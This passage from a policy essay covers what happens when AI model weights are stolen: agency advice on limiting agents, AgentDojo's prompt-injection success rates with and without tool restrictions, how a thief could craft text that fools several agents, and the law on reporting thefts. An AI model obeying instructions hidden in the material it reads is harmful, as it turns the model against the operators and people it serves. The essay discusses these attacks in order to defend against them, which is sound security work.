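Operators can also limit what a theft would reveal. CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on a plant's measurements may retain traces of them long after the plant would have deleted the data. Operators can refuse to let their suppliers train on such data.

### Limits on what a model may do

For plants, the same agencies recommend sending data from the OT network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. They advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and recommend switching to conventional automation or manual control whenever the AI's output goes outside set limits.

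In May 2026 six of the nine agencies added advice on AI agents. Its central point, as summarised by CISA (2026), is that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends starting agents on low-risk tasks and extending their freedom gradually. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and restricting it to tools from an approved list. The agencies advise planning deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended minimum permissions and human approval for sensitive actions.

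Two of the May recommendations could fail after a theft. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes an action of moderate importance. If all the agents run on the stolen model, an attacker who has found text that fools one may be able to fool the others with the same text. The agencies also recommend keeping a known good version to return to when an agent misbehaves, but that may be the version that was stolen.

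Some experimental evidence supports restricting the tools a model can use. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. The attacks succeeded about 58% of the time. When the model had to choose its tools before reading that material, and the software blocked all the others, the rate fell to about 7%. This defence can't help if the attacker needs only the tools that the task itself requires, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

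A fixed limit outside the model reduces losses even if the attack succeeds. In the earlier example, thieves with a copy of a bank's fraud model stole £2.4 million in six days through 200 payments a day of £2,000 each. If the bank had capped first payments to new accounts at £500, they would have stolen £600,000 with the same number of payments. The cap would also delay some customers buying a car or paying a builder.

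### Manual work and a second model

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. Incident plans should also explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

In March 2019, criminals encrypted the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Staff ran plants from printed instructions, and some retired employees who knew the old methods came back to help. Much of the production continued, though the attack cost the company about $70 million. The case suggests that manual skills are valuable in a crisis, but there is no comparison with a company that lacked them.

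A one-day drill without the model can cause only a short delay. Out-of-practice staff at the hospital group in the earlier example would leave 200 referrals unsorted that day, and could clear them with the model's help the next day. If regular drills kept staff able to sort 250 referrals a day by hand instead of 200, the backlog after a 70-day outage would be 10,500 instead of 14,000.

A second model reduces replacement time much more, from about 70 days to one in that example. It should come from another provider, and the operator should test it on the operator's own cases and get any required approval in advance. Sending it a small share of real work every week would reveal when an update has broken the connection. The operator may also need to reserve computing capacity, in case other customers want the same substitute.

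### What providers can do

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists basic protections for a model in use, including encrypting its weights, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and restricting access by role. The report explains why each should help but gives no measurements of how much.

Confidential computing tries to protect the decrypted weights too, by running the model in a part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. A tamper-resistant weight module would go further by holding the weights in a sealed device that outputs only the model's answers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth and the weight module eighth in importance among AI security measures.

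Confidential computing does not yet reliably protect against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server chips. A provider that rents computers from several cloud companies therefore still has to trust those companies' guards and technicians.

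Providers should store filters separately from the weights, under different keys, so that a thief who takes the weights can't also test attacks against the filters. If a separate filter stopped half of the forged invoices in the earlier example, the chance that one attempt succeeds would fall from about 11% to 5.5%.

A provider can also prepare a replacement model before any theft. The replacement has to differ substantially from the main model, and its weights have to be stored where the same thief is unlikely to reach them. Customers also need a chance to test it. For uses where a somewhat different answer does little harm, operators could approve an automatic switch in advance, which would avoid failed requests like those during the Fable 5 suspension.

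The provider then has to decide whom to warn and when. A public warning may alert the thief that investigators are close, or lead other criminals to look for the weights. If the provider already knows which customers use models that read and act on outsiders' input, it could warn them first.

### Measures that work against each other

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can't lose access to it through a provider's decision or a government order to the provider. But every attacker has white-box access to the base model from the first day, and nobody outside the operator monitors how people use it.

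The loss model shows when this exchange makes sense. A failed deployment loses $100,000 a day for 20 days, or $2 million. If a hosted model has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, and a theft has a one-in-four chance of leading to withdrawal, the expected loss from withdrawal is $10,000 a year. The expected loss from attacks is $8,000 × r, where r is the chance that an attacker can reach the model's input. An open-weight model carries no loss from withdrawal, but the chance that attackers have the weights rises from 2% to 100%, which raises the expected loss from attacks to $400,000 × r.

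Running the open-weight model is therefore better only if r is below about 2.6%. An assistant that reads only a utility's own manuals might fall below that threshold, but a program that reads invoices would not. The calculation is biased against open-weight models because it assumes that someone tries to attack every deployment they can reach, and it ignores other reasons for losing a hosted model. If those reasons add a 5% yearly chance of the same 20-day loss, the threshold rises to about 28%.

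A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by using a hosted model every day and keeping an open-weight one ready for emergencies. Attackers can study the reserve model as long as they like, but the hospital doesn't use it for live work until the main one fails.

Using more providers makes very large incidents rarer but gives thieves more targets, as in the earlier four-provider example. An operator can limit its own exposure by keeping its second model in reserve. A theft of that model then harms the operator only while the model is in use, though the operator has to find another backup.

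Frequent model changes make a thief's knowledge out of date, but the operator must test each new model. For example, a thief might steal a model at a random time between changes and need 30 days to prepare an attack, which would stop working when the operator changes models. Each new model might also need 30 days of testing.

| Time between changes | Average time the attack remains useful | Testing per year |
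|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 154 days | 30 days |
| 6 months | 64 days | 60 days |
| 3 months | 21 days | 120 days |

Changing a model frequently quickly shrinks the advantage an attacker gets from stealing it, but a small utility could hardly spend a third of the year testing new versions. The changes also have to be substantial, since attacks often work on fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Frequent changes are easiest to justify for a tool like a spam filter, which receives hostile input all day and can occasionally be wrong without much harm. For a control-room assistant that only staff can reach, a thoroughly tested old version is probably safer.

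### Who must report a theft

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, known in the law as models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail, though the European Commission says its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers covered by Article 55.

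The full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights. They have two days if their model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both periods start when they become aware of the model's involvement. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

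The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must report what it knows and record what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It is less certain which thefts must be reported. The deadlines apply where a model's involvement "led to" the breach, so a company could argue that they don't cover an ordinary theft in which the model played no part. The code's definition of exfiltration favours counting such thefts, because it includes a transfer by any unauthorised actor. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

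The code's security standard must cover threats from insiders and from outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, and a signatory could meet it and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

Providers can comply with the EU AI Act without signing the Code of Practice, and Meta declined to sign it. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These include the power to recall a model, so European operators could lose a model through a decision by the Commission as well as by the US government.

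California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A California company that discovered the theft of its best model might therefore not have to report it to the state if nobody had been hurt.

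New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered thefts of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. However, the amended definition of an incident appears to include California's condition that the theft must result in death or injury.

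| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for a theft | Duty to tell operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | AI Office and national authorities | 5 days | None in the reporting rules |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, if someone dies or is hurt | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, apparently on the same condition | None |
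| US securities rules | Companies with listed shares | The public | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material | Only through the public notice |

Public notice of a breach can also come late. US securities rules allow companies to delay disclosure for national security reasons, and the Justice Department approved a delay for F5 after state-backed hackers broke into its systems.

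Other laws may entitle an operator to a warning. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies, where appropriate, to warn customers of a significant cyber threat and explain how they can respond. This may cover model theft, depending on which company hosts the model and how regulators interpret the rule. If the stolen weights contain personal data from a hospital's fine-tuning, EU data protection law requires a company processing those data for the hospital to notify it without undue delay. Most operators, though, can rely only on their contract for a warning.

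### Critical suppliers to the financial sector

Finance has the strictest rules on suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. These rules should also cover hosted language models, which are technology services, although DORA doesn't mention them specifically.

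DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. The authorities consider how many important firms rely on a supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, European supervisors can therefore examine Amazon's part of the service but have no similar power over Anthropic.

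The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The Treasury had designated no companies by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

Designation would bring the UK closest to a duty to warn operators, because a critical third party has to notify affected financial firms, as well as regulators, of incidents that seriously disrupt its service or threaten the firms' data and assets. A theft of base weights may do neither, since the service continues and the weights belong to the provider. DORA has a similar weakness. Its contract rules make suppliers report developments that could stop them delivering the agreed service, but a model can keep running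 normally for years after it is stolen.

### Whether to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the US president designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. ARI applies four tests that CISA developed for new sectors. The organisations in the sector must provide common functions, and losing them must cause debilitating harm. Existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and the sector must stand to benefit from government coordination.

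Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give it a lead federal agency, which could work with companies on security standards and identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with companies. ARI also wants developers to come under CIRCIA, a 2022 law that provides for reporting serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Such reporting could cover a silent theft of weights that California's law misses, and CISA could then warn hospitals and utilities through its existing channels.

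A sceptic could point out that CISA proposed evaluating space as a possible critical infrastructure sector, but the White House left it out of its 2024 update of the sector list. Officials explained that space was already part of so many other sectors that a separate one made little sense. AI is also part of many other sectors, and the existing information technology sector already includes much of the software and cloud computing that AI depends on. ARI replies that regulators had authority over the main functions of space, while no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that stolen weights and distillation have no real equivalent elsewhere.

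Designation alone may not improve security much. Water has been a critical sector for decades, yet US inspectors found that most of the systems they checked violated basic requirements. Banks are better protected largely because supervisors can enforce rules. ARI partly accepts that enforcement matters, since it also asks Congress to fund research and to have CISA help develop enforceable standards. CISA might struggle with the extra work because roughly a third of its staff left in 2025.

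ARI also defines the sector very broadly, including chip factories, data centres and delivery platforms as well as model developers. A narrower alternative would be to require developers to report thefts of weights and to set up a centre for sharing warnings, which the White House proposed in its AI plan of July 2025. That would address the most obvious gap for operators sooner. Designation would offer more if Congress also gave the lead agency money and powers.

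### Guarding weights or preparing operators

SL5 is the security level meant to stop the most capable states. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that reaching it would require isolated networks, specialised hardware and help from national security agencies, and they expected this to take at least five years. There appears to be no public estimate of the total cost. SL5 would also slow developers' research, because engineers could no longer work freely with the weights.

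If securing a $10 billion data centre to SL5 added 10% to its price, the extra cost would be $1 billion. The same money would provide $20,000 for better security at each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Both uses would protect a town from a thief with a stolen model, but better security at the water systems would also stop attackers who use an open-weight model or log in with the password 1111.

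In the earlier loss model, guarding weights saves more than preparing for faster replacement if one considers only theft. With 100 deployments and a replacement time of 20 days, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year. Halving the chance of theft saves $1.2 million of that, while halving replacement time saves $0.7 million. With twice as many deployments and twice the replacement time, the savings are $3.3 million and $2.8 million, so as dependence grows, preparation becomes almost as valuable as guarding weights.

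But operators can lose access to a model without a theft, as they did in June 2026. Suppose there is also a 2% yearly chance of an equally long withdrawal for some other reason. In the smaller example, halving replacement time would then save $2.7 million a year, more than twice as much as halving the chance of theft. These figures exclude the cost of each measure, for which nobody has good data.

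Preparation also starts to help sooner. A hospital can restrict its model's permissions this month, but if SL5 takes five years and the chance of theft stays at 2% a year, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one theft before SL5 is ready. The delay is equally a reason to start work on SL5 now, since the models of the early 2030s may be much more dangerous if stolen.

The strongest argument for weight security is that it protects people who can't prepare for an attack. When one developer improves its security, it helps protect every town that someone with a stolen model might attack, including those with a part-time water operator and no IT staff. This protection against hacking may be brief, though, if open-weight models continue to catch up within 4 to 7 months. It would last longer if they fell further behind, or if governments decided that some future abilities were too dangerous for anyone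 to publish.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked measures differently by importance than by cost-effectiveness. They rated a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important measure. Two kinds of hardware for protecting weights were in the top ten for importance, but no such hardware was among the six measures rated most cost-effective. Incident plans came third on that list and sharing information about incidents came sixth. Specifications for red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it, came second. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

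The best use of money depends on who is spending it. A hospital can do almost nothing about its provider's security, so it should spend on an inventory, a drill and a tested backup. A developer should aim for SL4 on its most capable models before SL5, because SL4 would stop the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. Developers won't pay for all the protection that society needs, since much of the loss from a theft would fall on other people. This gives governments a reason to fund the isolated networks and secure hardware that SL5 requires, but they should first pay for the much cheaper work of closing obvious gaps at small utilities.
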